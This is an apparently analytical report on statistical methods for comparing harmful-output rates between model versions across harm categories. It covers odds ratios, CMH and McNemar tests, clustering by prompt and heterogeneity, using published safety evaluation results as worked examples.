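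Prompts within a category vary in risk, so non-collapsibility makes the category-level odds ratio closer to 1 than the paired one. In the three categories that improved, the category-level odds ratios are about 0.5 and the paired ones about 0.3. *Mantel-Haenszel Estimators of Odds Ratios for Stratified Dependent Binomial Data* (Suesse and Liu, 2010) calls the category-level odds ratio "population-averaged" and the paired one "subject-specific", where the subjects here are prompts.

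Most readers of a safety report want to know how often a model produces harmful output, so the category-level odds ratio is the more natural choice. The paired odds ratio is also harder to interpret. If the evaluator sets the models to give the same response every time, each prompt's odds of failure are either zero or infinite, and 0.42 is not the odds ratio for any prompt. It still means that 2.4 prompts improved for every one that got worse. If responses vary, some of those changes are due to chance. A prompt that draws a harmful response half the time from both versions will be discordant in half of all evaluations.

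The category-level figure can still account for the pairing. Including the covariance in the variance of the pooled odds ratio narrows its 95% interval from 0.48–0.73 to about 0.50–0.70. When strata contain only a few shared prompts, the ordinary Mantel–Haenszel estimate differs from the population-averaged value, because pairs of responses to the same prompt make up a larger share of ad and bc. The difference is negligible with hundreds of prompts per category. Suesse and Liu derived an estimator and a variance formula that work for both large and small strata.

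The homogeneity test should use the same type of odds ratio as the report. Equal paired odds ratios do not guarantee equal category-level ones, since prompts may vary in risk more within one category than another. To test the category-level ratios, the evaluator can calculate Cochran's Q with standard errors that include the covariance. Including it raises Q from 18.1 to 24.0 in the example.

### Counting repeated responses as separate prompts

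Suppose the weapons category contains 40 prompts instead of 400, and the evaluator samples ten responses per prompt from each version. Each version again produces 400 responses, of which 8 are harmful for the old version and 24 for the new. One prompt gets eight harmful responses from each version. Two others each get eight from the new version and none from the old. The remaining 37 prompts get no harmful responses from either version.

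The CMH test on the 2×2 table gives a statistic of 8.3 and a p-value of 0.004, but it treats the data as if they came from 400 separate prompts. Only two prompts got worse, and if chance decided which version did worse on each, the same version would do worse on both half the time. A test that treats each prompt as one unit therefore gives a p-value of 0.5. The evaluator has good evidence that these two prompts now elicit harmful responses, but hardly any that weapons prompts in general have become more likely to do so.

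The size of the error depends on how consistent the responses are. Let K be the number of responses per prompt from each version, ρ the correlation between two responses by the same version to the same prompt, and r the correlation across prompts between the two versions' true failure rates. If the versions have equal overall failure rates and the same ρ, then

true variance / assumed variance = 1 + ρ[K(1 − r) − 1]

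When r is zero, this reduces to 1 + ρ(K − 1), the survey statistician Leslie Kish's "design effect". *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites the design effect in arguing that evaluators should analyse results by test item. With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.8, single responses from the two versions have a correlation of 0.4, about the same as on the fraud prompts.

| Responses per prompt (K) | True variance / assumed variance | False positives at the 5% level |
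|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 11% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 22% |
| 100 | 10.5 | 55% |

In this table, a false positive means finding a difference when the two versions fail equally often over all prompts of this kind, though their failure rates differ on individual prompts. At five responses per prompt, the benefit of giving both versions the same prompts and the harm from repeating each prompt happen to cancel. At 100, the usual test does about as well as random guessing.

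Even weak correlation between responses to the same prompt can matter. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested refusals of biology questions, attributes only 2.2% of the variation in outcomes to the prompt. By Kish's formula, with 100 responses per prompt, that would make the variance of a failure rate about 3.2 times what it would be if the responses were independent. The 2.2% is pooled across many models, and repeated responses from a single model probably agree more. The paper rightly adjusts its standard errors for prompts.

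Paraphrases, translations and variations on a scenario cause the same problem. Garg and colleagues had versions of each prompt in six languages, so they grouped responses by original prompt in their regression. Judging errors can also cluster by prompt. When a native speaker checked 320 of the judge's labels in Telugu, four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. Collecting more responses to those four prompts would have added errors without averaging them out.

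### Miller's error bars

Language-model evaluators usually start with Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. For two models on the same test, the paper recommends calculating the difference in score on each question and then the standard error of those differences. If a model answers a question several times, its score on that question is the average over those answers.

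When questions come in related groups, Miller adds the products of deviations within each group to the variance. The resulting clustered standard errors can be much larger than the naive ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the test was about as informative as 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

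Miller's paper covers average scores and differences between them, not odds ratios. An evaluator can extend its approach to the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio by bootstrapping whole prompts, the same method used for judge errors. In each round, the evaluator samples prompts with replacement from each category, keeping the category's original number of prompts, and recalculates the odds ratio. The middle 95% of these odds ratios is the 95% confidence interval. Hu and colleagues resampled prompts this way, keeping all six models' responses to each prompt together.

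If groups of prompts share an origin, the evaluator should resample whole groups. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) uses 480 prompts, written by expressing each of 24 biomedical scenarios in 20 ways. It resamples scenarios for its confidence intervals and compares models with permutation tests, which repeatedly swap two models' results on whole scenarios.

Twenty-four scenarios may be enough for an overall comparison, but each of the six risk domains has only four. Four scenarios allow 16 patterns of swaps, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125, however many prompts the evaluator derives from them. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six independent scenarios. Clustered standard errors don't avoid the problem. According to *GYROval*, they need about 50 clusters, and with 11 to 20, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

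### These prompts or all such prompts

An evaluator might instead ask only whether the new version does better on the prompts in the test set. The choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty, and collecting many responses per prompt is the right approach. The CMH test with each prompt as a stratum suits this question if repeated responses to the same prompt are independent. In the example with 40 weapons prompts, the test gives a statistic of 19.0 and a p-value of about 0.00001, because two prompts clearly got worse.

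*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of a publication by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same distinction for tests of ability. It separates a model's performance on the questions in the test ("benchmark accuracy") from its performance on all similar questions ("generalized accuracy"). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In its analysis of 22 models, NIST also uses mixed-effects models to estimate how much results vary between questions and between repeated answers to one question.

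A developer checking whether an update fixed a set list of known jailbreaks needs only the narrower claim. The claim that the new version is safer on fraud extends to prompts nobody has tested, so it needs the wider interval. Even that interval somewhat understates the uncertainty, because test prompts are not a random sample of everything users might ask.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* shows how far apart the two intervals can be. The study tested four models on 90 prompts, five in each of 18 risk categories, sampling each prompt up to 100 times. At temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, Gemma 3N gave harmful responses in 5.4% of 9,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the standard error would be 0.24 percentage points. If each prompt always produced the same outcome, it would be 2.4 points, because there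 would be only 90 independent observations. The paper warns that assuming independence may be too optimistic, and it resamples prompts when comparing temperatures.

The study's main result is that repeated sampling exposes failures that a few responses miss. For every model, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower in the repeated test than after three responses. Part of this drop comes simply from making more attempts, since a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 3% chance of failing at least once in three attempts and a 63% chance in 100. The number of prompts with at least one failure is therefore a poor basis for comparing versions unless both have had the same number of attempts.

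### How many responses to sample

More responses per prompt reduce only one part of the uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates variation between test items, between wordings and between repeated responses. The first shrinks only with more items, the second only with more wordings, and the third only with more responses. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two responses per question cut the variance of the model's average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

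With the correlations used in the table of false positives, sampling ten responses per prompt instead of one would reduce the variance of the difference between two versions by 75%, and sampling an unlimited number would reduce it by 83%. Using ten times as many prompts would reduce it by 90%. New prompts are therefore more useful than extra responses for a claim about a whole category, although good prompts take more work to write than extra responses take to sample.

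Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove random variation, because this changes the behaviour under test. In the repeated-sampling study, GPT-OSS 20B's failure rate was about 8% at temperature zero and 3% at 0.8, although the study counted gibberish as a failure, and most of the failures at temperature zero were gibberish. An evaluator should use the temperature at which people will use the model.

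*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two models. In simulations of four equally good models, testing all six pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. A developer comparing several candidate updates with the current version faces a similar risk.

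His real data also show that adjusting for category alone gains little precision. Six models answered the same 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. A mixed model that grouped the questions only by subject gave a standard error of 1.57 percentage points for the difference between two models, close to the figure for independent samples. Grouping the responses by question as well reduced it to 1.30, near the 1.28 from Miller's paired method. Harm categories in a safety evaluation correspond to the subjects here, so a CMH test stratified only by category misses most of the precision that shared prompts offer.

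## What the pooled figure means when categories differ

In the example where the weapons failure rate tripled, the pooled odds ratio is 0.59, but no category has an odds ratio close to that. Three are about 0.5 and the fourth is 3.13. Statisticians have disagreed for decades about whether a pooled odds ratio means anything when the categories' odds ratios differ this much.

Breslow and Day wrote in 1980 that if the data are inconsistent with a common odds ratio, the pooled estimate and the CMH test "are of little interest", and the analyst should try to explain the variation instead. Keiding and Clayton's *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2014) describes a similar concern in a 1962 paper by Kilpatrick, who was comparing death rates between social classes. Kilpatrick advised testing for heterogeneity before using any summary index. He warned that without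 enough data for such a test, conclusions based only on the index "may apply to none of the individuals studied".

In 1959, Mantel and Haenszel called the assumption of a constant relative risk "usually untenable" and presented their odds ratio as a weighted average that did not need it. Keiding and Clayton disagree, arguing that the average is useful only if the odds ratios are roughly stable across strata. They also describe a middle position from 1968, when Kalton argued that an estimate is meaningful only if the effect is nearly constant, but that a significance test requires less constancy.

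### What the estimates approach

Noma and Nagashima (2016), in *A Note on the Mantel-Haenszel Estimators*, worked out what the pooled figures approach as the data grow, without assuming a common effect. In each category, let the old version's true failure rate be p₀ and the new version's p₁, with n₀ and n₁ responses, and let w = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁). The three Mantel–Haenszel estimates approach

Risk difference: Σw(p₁ − p₀) / Σw

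Risk ratio: Σwp₁ / Σwp₀

Odds ratio: Σwp₁(1 − p₀) / Σwp₀(1 − p₁)

Each pooled figure is a weighted average of the category effects, with weights w for the risk difference, wp₀ for the risk ratio and wp₀(1 − p₁) for the odds ratio.

When each category has as many responses from the old version as from the new one, w is proportional to the category's size, so the pooled risk difference and risk ratio equal those calculated from the totals. In the example with the tripled weapons rate, the old version fails on 248 of 1,600 prompts (15.5%) and the new one on 160 (10.0%), so the risk difference is −5.5 percentage points and the risk ratio is 0.65. Both figures correctly describe the whole test set, however much the categories differ.

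The match is only approximate when the numbers are unequal. Noma and Nagashima use data on 4,901 breast cancer patients, about half of whom took the drug tamoxifen.

| Cancer in the lymph nodes at surgery | Recurrence with tamoxifen | Recurrence without | Risk ratio | Risk difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 368 of 1,215 (30.3%) | 253 of 760 (33.3%) | 0.91 | −3.0 |
| No | 96 of 1,334 (7.2%) | 171 of 1,592 (10.7%) | 0.67 | −3.5 |

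Overall, about 18% of patients had a recurrence whether or not they took tamoxifen, because those who took it were more likely to have cancer in the lymph nodes. The Mantel–Haenszel risk ratio, which adjusts for this, is 0.830. The paper also calculates a standardised risk ratio of 0.832, which compares the estimated recurrence rate if everyone in the study had taken tamoxifen with the rate if nobody had. Both methods give a risk difference of −3.3 percentage points.

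The paper then simulates 25,000 datasets for each of many settings, keeping the effect fixed in one group and varying it in the other. The average Mantel–Haenszel estimate stayed close to the standardised one even when one group's risk ratio was twice the other's, or when tamoxifen helped one group and harmed the other. The estimates stayed close because the share of patients taking tamoxifen was fairly similar in the two groups (62% and 46%), which kept w nearly proportional to group size.

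The Mantel–Haenszel and standardised rate differences matched less closely in a study of deaths among current and past users of clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, because current users made up 80% of the observation time in the younger group and 69% in the older one. In one simulated setting, current use lowered the death rate by 389 per 100,000 person-years among younger patients and raised it by about 1,600 among older ones. The Mantel–Haenszel difference averaged −125 and the standardised difference −184. Noma and Nagashima conclude that the pooled figures approximate an average effect when the strata differ moderately, but advise against pooling when they differ greatly.

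### Why the odds ratio is harder to interpret

The pooled odds ratio is an average of the category odds ratios, but it does not describe the test set as a whole in the way that a pooled risk difference or risk ratio does. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (2016) shows that the overall risk difference or risk ratio is always a weighted average of the category values. Odds ratios are non-collapsible, so the overall odds ratio need not be a weighted average of the category odds ratios.

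Noma and Nagashima therefore interpret the pooled odds ratio as an average effect only when the outcome is rare, because it then approximates a risk ratio. In their simulations with baseline risks of 5% to 10%, the pooled odds ratio nearly matched the standardised risk ratio. The approximation is worse in the tamoxifen data, where nearly a third of one group had a recurrence: the pooled odds ratio is 0.78 and the risk ratio is 0.83. In the weapons example, the pooled odds ratio is 0.59 and the risk ratio is 0.65. Jailbreak tests with high failure rates would produce much larger gaps between the two ratios.

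Keiding and Clayton object that the top and bottom of the Mantel–Haenszel formula are not averages of any meaningful quantity. That seems too strong when both versions answer equally many prompts, because the pooled odds ratio then has a definite meaning. Suppose we pick a category at random, in proportion to its size, and draw one response from each version within it. In the weapons example, the new version's response is the only harmful one 8.0% of the time, and the old version's is the only harmful one 13.5% of the time. The pooled odds ratio, 0.59, is the first probability divided by the second. This relationship holds however much the odds ratios vary between categories, though few readers of a safety report will want to know that ratio.

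The direction of the pooled odds ratio is easier to interpret than its size. If each version gives n responses in a category, ad − bc equals n(a − c). So the pooled odds ratio is below 1 exactly when the new version gives fewer harmful responses in total than the other.

### Whose average it is

The three pooled measures weight the categories very differently.

| Category | Odds ratio | Weight | Risk ratio | Weight | Risk difference (points) | Weight |
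|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 0.49 | 33% | 0.55 | 32% | −9.0 | 25% |
| Self-harm | 0.50 | 18% | 0.53 | 16% | −4.75 | 25% |
| Weapons | 3.13 | 3.5% | 3.00 | 3% | +4.0 | 25% |
| Fraud | 0.50 | 46% | 0.59 | 48% | −12.25 | 25% |
| Pooled | 0.59 | | 0.65 | | −5.5 | |

Fraud has 13 times as much weight as weapons in the pooled odds ratio because the old version failed on fraud prompts far more often. Developers have probably worked hardest on the most dangerous categories, so those categories may well have the fewest failures and the least weight.

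The pooled odds ratio can therefore stay below 1, suggesting that the new version is safer, while a rare failure becomes common. If the results in the other three categories stayed the same, the pooled odds ratio would not reach 1 until the new version failed on 112 of the 400 weapons prompts, or 28%, which is fourteen times the old version's rate.

If the old version had never failed on weapons prompts, the category's odds ratio would be infinite and its weight zero, so the pooled figure would no longer be a weighted average. The formula would still give a pooled odds ratio, which would be 0.62 with 24 weapons failures from the new version and none from the old.

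The weights also depend on which version the evaluator treats as the baseline. Dividing the old version's odds by the new version's turns the pooled odds ratio into its reciprocal, 1.69, which expresses the same result. But 1.69 is a weighted average of the reciprocal category odds ratios, with weapons given 18% of the weight. Neither percentage is a judgement about how much weapons matter.

Other weights can reverse the conclusion. For trials that test one drug on several kinds of cancer, *Frequentist analysis of basket trials with one-sample Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (2023) notes that the pooled risk difference weights each kind by its number of patients but the pooled risk ratio does not, and it proposes a risk ratio that does. In the weapons example, weighting the four risk ratios by category size gives an average of 1.17, which suggests that the new version of the model is worse, although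 it gives 35% fewer harmful responses. One large ratio can outweigh several small ones in such an average, just as common failures can outweigh rare ones under the Mantel–Haenszel weights.

The risk difference weights each category by its number of prompts, which is at least easy to explain. But rare failures have little influence on it, because even a large relative change in a rare failure is a small change in percentage points. The weapons failure rate tripled, a rise of only 4 points, while the cybercrime failure rate fell by less than half, a drop of 9 points.

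### Standard errors without a common effect

Qiu and colleagues prove that the Mantel–Haenszel risk difference in a randomised trial estimates the average treatment effect, which is the difference between the outcome rates if the whole population received one treatment or the other. The proof doesn't assume that the effect is constant. It covers a few large strata, many small ones, and mixtures of the two, but it somewhat limits how widely the effects can vary among small strata. The average treatment effect doesn't depend on how the analyst draws the strata, and Qiu and colleagues argue that it is easier to interpret than an average with Mantel–Haenszel weights.

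In a trial, the population consists of patients like those who enrolled. In a model evaluation, it is the evaluator's own mix of prompts.

The estimate may be sound even when its standard error is wrong. Qiu and colleagues show that a variance formula by Tosiya Sato, now the default in SAS, is not valid when the risk difference varies across strata, contrary to what Noma and Nagashima had stated. An older formula by Greenland and Robins works with varying effects if the strata are large, but it gives standard errors that are too small when there are many small strata. Qiu and colleagues correct this mainly by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance in each arm of each stratum.

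The simulations covered 54 scenarios with 1,000 runs each. When the effects varied strongly, Sato's 95% intervals contained the intended average about 97.5% of the time, and tests based on his formula had up to 8% less power than tests based on the new formula. Intervals from the stratified Newcombe method, another common choice, contained that average up to 99% of the time, with up to 23.6% less power. With milder variation, the coverage of Sato's intervals could fall below 95%. In one scenario, they contained the population average only 92.9% of the time.

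Schnuerch and colleagues still consider Sato's formula appropriate when the analyst treats the strata as fixed. But with equal numbers in both arms, it overstates the variance, and the excess grows with the spread of the risk differences. This hardly matters in the weapons example, where the standard error is 1.15 percentage points by Sato's formula and 1.14 by Greenland and Robins's. If the responses are independent, the 5.5-point fall has a 95% interval of 3.3 to 7.7 points. An evaluator with a few large categories can use either formula, but one who crosses topics with attack techniques should use Qiu and colleagues' version.

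The usual variance formula for the pooled odds ratio might be inaccurate when categories differ, because its derivation replaces each table's odds ratio with the pooled one. Noma and Nagashima tested the formula on simulated studies with two large strata, where one odds ratio was between half and twice the other. The formula's average standard error was always within 0.003 of the true value, which was about 0.15. In the weapons example, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.1106 for the log of the pooled odds ratio, and a calculation that does not assume a common odds ratio gives 0.1105. The interval of 0.48 to 0.73 is therefore a good one for the weighted average, but it does not describe the odds ratio in any particular category.

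Noma and Nagashima go slightly too far when they say that the formula is valid in large samples however the odds ratios vary. Suppose the old version fails half the time in each of two equal categories, while the new version fails 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. The formula then overestimates the standard error by about 21%. Differences this large are unlikely between successive versions of a model, except perhaps when the categories are attack techniques.

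### What the CMH test can detect

The CMH test can be valid even when the pooled estimate is hard to interpret, but the null hypothesis must be specified. The strong null is that the two models have the same harmful-output rate in every category. The weak null is only that the differences average to zero, so lower rates in some categories may offset higher rates in others. The CMH test is widely accepted as valid for the strong null.

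Qiu and colleagues say that the test does not control the false-positive rate for the weak null. Glimm proves that it does in large samples, provided that the two treatment groups are equally large within each stratum. The two papers make different assumptions about the strata, and the disagreement comes down to one term in the variance. With equal groups, the CMH test estimates the variance in each stratum from the average failure rate, p̄ = (p₀ + p₁)/2, and

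p̄(1 − p̄) = ½[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] + ¼(p₁ − p₀)²

The part in square brackets reflects the real sampling variation within the stratum. The last term is extra and is zero only if the two rates are equal. If the stratum sizes are fixed, the test therefore divides by too large a variance and rejects the weak null too rarely. Glimm instead treats the stratum sizes as random, since a trial can't control exactly how many patients of each type enrol. When the effects differ, this randomness adds variance to the overall difference, and under the weak null it adds exactly as much as the extra term.

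With equal groups, the test is therefore exact if the stratum sizes are random and slightly conservative if they are fixed. Qiu and colleagues' warning applies fully when the groups are unequal. Glimm gives an extreme example with four equally common strata. Without treatment, the response rate is 30% in every stratum. With treatment, it is 55% in two strata and 5% in the other two, so the average effect is zero.

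| Share of patients treated | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 2.5% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | about 8.7% |

The test rejects too often when the larger group has the smaller variance, as the treated group does here. Fixing the stratum sizes would reduce the 5% to about 4.1% and the 8.7% to about 8.3%.

Harm categories in a test set have fixed sizes, so the test is conservative when an evaluator sends the same number of prompts to both versions. The effect is usually tiny. If the old version failed on 10% of prompts in all four categories and the new one failed on 15% in two and 5% in the other two, the false-positive rate would be about 4.9% instead of 5%. The false-positive rate is a greater concern when an evaluator compares 900 responses per category from the new version with 100 from the old one.

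The large-sample result also holds in small trials. Glimm simulated 100,000 trials per setting, with 100 or 200 patients in four or eight strata. At a nominal one-sided rate of 2.5%, the CMH test had a false-positive rate between 2.3% and 2.6% under both null hypotheses. A Wald test, which divides the estimated risk difference by its estimated standard error, had a rate between 2.7% and 4.0%.

Qiu and colleagues recommend a Wald test that uses their own standard error, as the interval does, so that the two can't contradict each other. Glimm's simulations don't settle whether this is a good idea, because they used a simpler standard error without the n − 1 correction.

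Both papers assume that patients' outcomes are independent, which does not hold when both versions answer the same prompts. Qiu and colleagues leave variance estimation for matched pairs to other work. If each version answers each prompt once, sharing prompts makes the CMH test even more conservative, and McNemar's test is the better choice. The difference between McNemar's two discordant counts equals the difference in total failures, so it is also a test of the average change and does not need a common odds ratio.

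The average risk difference is also easy to use when both models answer the same prompts. With the discordant counts assumed earlier for the weapons example, its standard error falls from 1.14 to 0.90 points, and the 95% interval for the improvement narrows to 3.7–7.3 points.

A valid test of the weak null may still test the wrong hypothesis. If the new version had 112 weapons failures, the CMH statistic would be exactly zero. Glimm points out that when effects in a clinical trial have opposite signs, an average of zero means only that benefit and harm cancel in that particular mix of patients, and the analyst needs to address the differences between the effects.

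### The common effect depends on the scale

Whether the categories differ can depend on the measure. In the original four-category example, where the weapons failure rate halves, the odds ratios are between 0.49 and 0.50. The risk differences for the same counts range from −2.5 percentage points for weapons to −12.25 for fraud. The Breslow–Day statistic is about 0.01, so the data fit a common odds ratio almost perfectly. Cochran's Q, applied to the risk differences, is 11.9 on three degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.008. An analyst could therefore correctly report that the improvement was uniform in odds ratios but varied significantly in risk differences.

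Lee (2014), in *Estimation of a Common Effect Parameter from Follow-Up Data*, warns of such conflicts and notes that no scale is universally accepted as the best. One of the paper's datasets shows the reverse pattern. In a trial of tolbutamide, 7.5% of patients under 55 died with the drug and 4.2% with a placebo. Among older patients, the figures were 22.4% and 18.8%. The risk differences are almost the same, at 3.4 and 3.6 points, but the odds ratios are 1.88 and 1.25. (With only 51 deaths, the trial can't show whether the true odds ratios differ.)

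The way an update works sometimes suggests a natural scale. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks half of the harmful responses in every category, so the risk ratio is always 0.5. The odds ratio is 0.49 where the old failure rate was 5%, 0.41 where it was 30%, and 0.08 for an attack technique that worked 91% of the time before the filter. With enough data, the Breslow–Day test would reject a common odds ratio, even though the filter blocked the same proportion of harmful responses in every category.

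Lee suggests a different measure, the "peril ratio", which compares the shares of people who avoid the disease. It is constant if the exposure and the stratifying variable never act together to cause the disease. In the original example, the share of safe responses rises by 2.6% for weapons and 17.5% for fraud, so the effect is not constant on that scale either.

An older argument for the odds ratio comes from Cochran. As Keiding and Clayton recount, he wrote in 1954 that when rates vary from near zero to 50%, experience suggests that a difference is more likely to be constant on the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds) or the similar probit scale. A constant risk difference is often implausible for safety data, because the failure rate cannot fall by 12 percentage points in a category where the old version fails only 5% of the time. But Cochran's experience did not include language models,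 and his remark gives no reason to expect the same odds ratio in every harm category.

If the new version fails less often than the old one in some categories and more often in others, the effect varies across categories whether it is measured as an odds ratio, a risk ratio or a risk difference. This is because all three measures give the same direction within a category. If the new version fails more often on weapons prompts, for example, both ratios are above 1 and the risk difference is above zero.

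## Whether safety changes are uniform across harm categories

The odds ratio between two models can be the same in every harm category even if the models fail more often in some categories than in others. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models on prompts in 18 categories. On average, 13.5% of responses to prompts about child abuse were unsafe, compared with 2.2% of responses to requests for personal information. If an update halved the odds of an unsafe response in both categories, the rates would fall to about 7.2% and 1.1%, and a pooled odds ratio of 0.5 would describe both changes correctly. The pooled odds ratio would be misleading if the update halved the odds in one category and did not change them in the other.

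### Why an update may affect categories differently

Developers often aim safeguards at particular harms. In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. According to the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards), Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. An evaluator who compared the two should expect a large difference in biology and cybersecurity and little or none in harassment.

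Such safeguards also change between releases. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Anthropic loosened one rule for Claude Opus 5, which is now allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities at every access level. A test captures these changes only if its prompts pass through the same safeguards that users face.

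A developer may also change what counts as a violation. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, a model had to refuse any prompt that sought, or came close to seeking, advice on wrongdoing. The new policy's test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a model may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars. If a judge applied the old policy to the old version and the new policy to the new one, the odds ratio for illicit behaviour would reflect the policy change as well as any change in the model.

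OpenAI changed its training along with the policy. Earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, while GPT-5 learned to give as much help as the policy allows, which for a risky request might mean general information without working details. OpenAI scored each response by multiplying its helpfulness score by its safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer scored zero however helpful it was. The change should matter most for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and in OpenAI's data most of those concern illicit behaviour.

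Yuan and colleagues found that safety changes were uneven across harm categories. They collected four responses from every model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT use. In a controlled experiment, they compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The new training method made responses safer on ambiguous requests about illicit behaviour and on malicious requests for hate speech, but slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. A single odds ratio for the illicit category would therefore combine the improvement on ambiguous requests with the decline on malicious ones.

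They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 was safer in all four categories (illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information), though by different amounts. The new policy does not explain all of the improvement, because outside reviewers who never saw it rated 90% of GPT-5's responses to a sample of illicit-behaviour prompts as safe, compared with 85% of o3's. The paper plots the category results as rates, but the Breslow–Day test needs counts.

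Finally, models have little room to improve in some categories. OpenAI wrote of GPT-5 that recent models perform close to perfectly on its standard test of disallowed requests, and that the test is no longer useful for detecting small changes. If an update halves harmful output in every category, but labelling errors still cause a few responses in each to be counted as harmful, the odds ratio will be closer to 1 where failures are rare, as in the earlier self-harm example with an imperfect judge.

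### What developers report about successive versions

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like earlier models on prompts about harmful use, user wellbeing and bias, but showed some regressions in discussions of suicide and self-harm. An overall odds ratio near 1 could easily have hidden this uneven change. Anthropic largely addressed the regressions by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions) of its claude.ai app, so an evaluator might get different self-harm results from the app than from the model without those instructions.

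Other reports describe the overall pattern only in words, so readers can't calculate an odds ratio from them. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1's results "mixed" compared with Mythos 5's and found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including some from human testers trying to break its safeguards.

In the GPT-5.5 Instant system card, OpenAI compares the model with GPT-5.3 Instant in each category of disallowed content, using an exact McNemar's test on prompts given to both models. The models differed significantly only on gore and sexual content, and OpenAI calls them comparable in every other category.

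Separate tests for each category can't show that the update affected gore and sexual content differently from everything else. Suppose that in one category 15 prompts got worse and 30 got better, and in another 5 got worse and 10 got better. The paired odds ratio is 0.5 in both, but the exact p-values are about 0.04 and 0.30 because the second category has less data. To find out whether the effects differ, the evaluator has to compare the categories directly. A table of scores with asterisks for significance contains neither the discordant counts for that comparison nor the counts for the Breslow–Day test.

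Results from several system cards are also hard to combine. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment evaluations and renamed the violence category "gore". In its August updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI avoids this problem in those updates by listing successive versions side by side in one table.

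The choice of prompts can also distort the comparison. OpenAI built the test set used for GPT-5.6 around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Because the set over-represents the older models' weaknesses, it can make a newer model look better than it would on ordinary prompts. This bias could easily be stronger in some categories than in others.

### A test on published counts

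*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, the comparison of Mistral-Large variants, gives enough detail to recover some counts. The odds ratios below are not in the paper and were calculated from its percentages for this report.

| Prompts | "Helpful" variant complied | "SA" variant complied | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 15 of 56 | 2 of 56 | 0.10 |
| Cybercrime | 29 of 67 | 24 of 67 | 0.73 |
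| All others | 61 of 177 | 36 of 177 | 0.49 |

The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 0.47. The Breslow–Day statistic is about 6.1 on two degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.05. Three quarters of the statistic comes from the chemical and biological prompts, where the SA variant complied only twice.

This is modest evidence that the effects differ. Both variants answered the same prompts, which makes the test conservative. But chemical and cybercrime prompts have their own rows in the table because their results looked so different, and choosing groups that way makes the p-value too small. There may also be differences among the remaining categories, which the last row combines. A proper test would use the paired results for every HarmBench category.

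### Eight multimodal models

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* covers four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus) and their successors. Twenty-six people experienced in attacking models wrote 363 scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. Of the resulting 726 prompts, 334 concerned illegal activity, 256 unethical behaviour and 136 disinformation. Annotators rated each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written it, and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

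By that measure, GPT and Claude got worse, while Pixtral and Qwen improved. GPT's rate of successful attacks rose from 19% to 27%.

A later study, *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the first half of that finding. It tested the same four newer models on the same scenarios in English and Mexican Spanish. It used ratings from only nine of its 12 English-speaking annotators, to match the Spanish-speaking panel in size, age and gender. With nine annotators, GPT-5's English rate was 18.1%, slightly below GPT-4o's 19.2%. Claude's rate changed little, from 10.7% to 11.3%. If both papers used the same ratings, the three omitted annotators must have rated about half of GPT-5's responses as harmful.

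The choice of annotators has much less effect on whether the change appears uniform. The next table separates prompts with images from text-only prompts. Neither paper reports these odds ratios, but they can be calculated from the published rates.

| Family and prompt type | Old model | New model, 12 annotators | Odds ratio | New model, 9 annotators | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, image | 8.4% | 27.4% | 4.1 | 18.6% | 2.5 |
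| GPT, text | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.82 | 17.7% | 0.50 |
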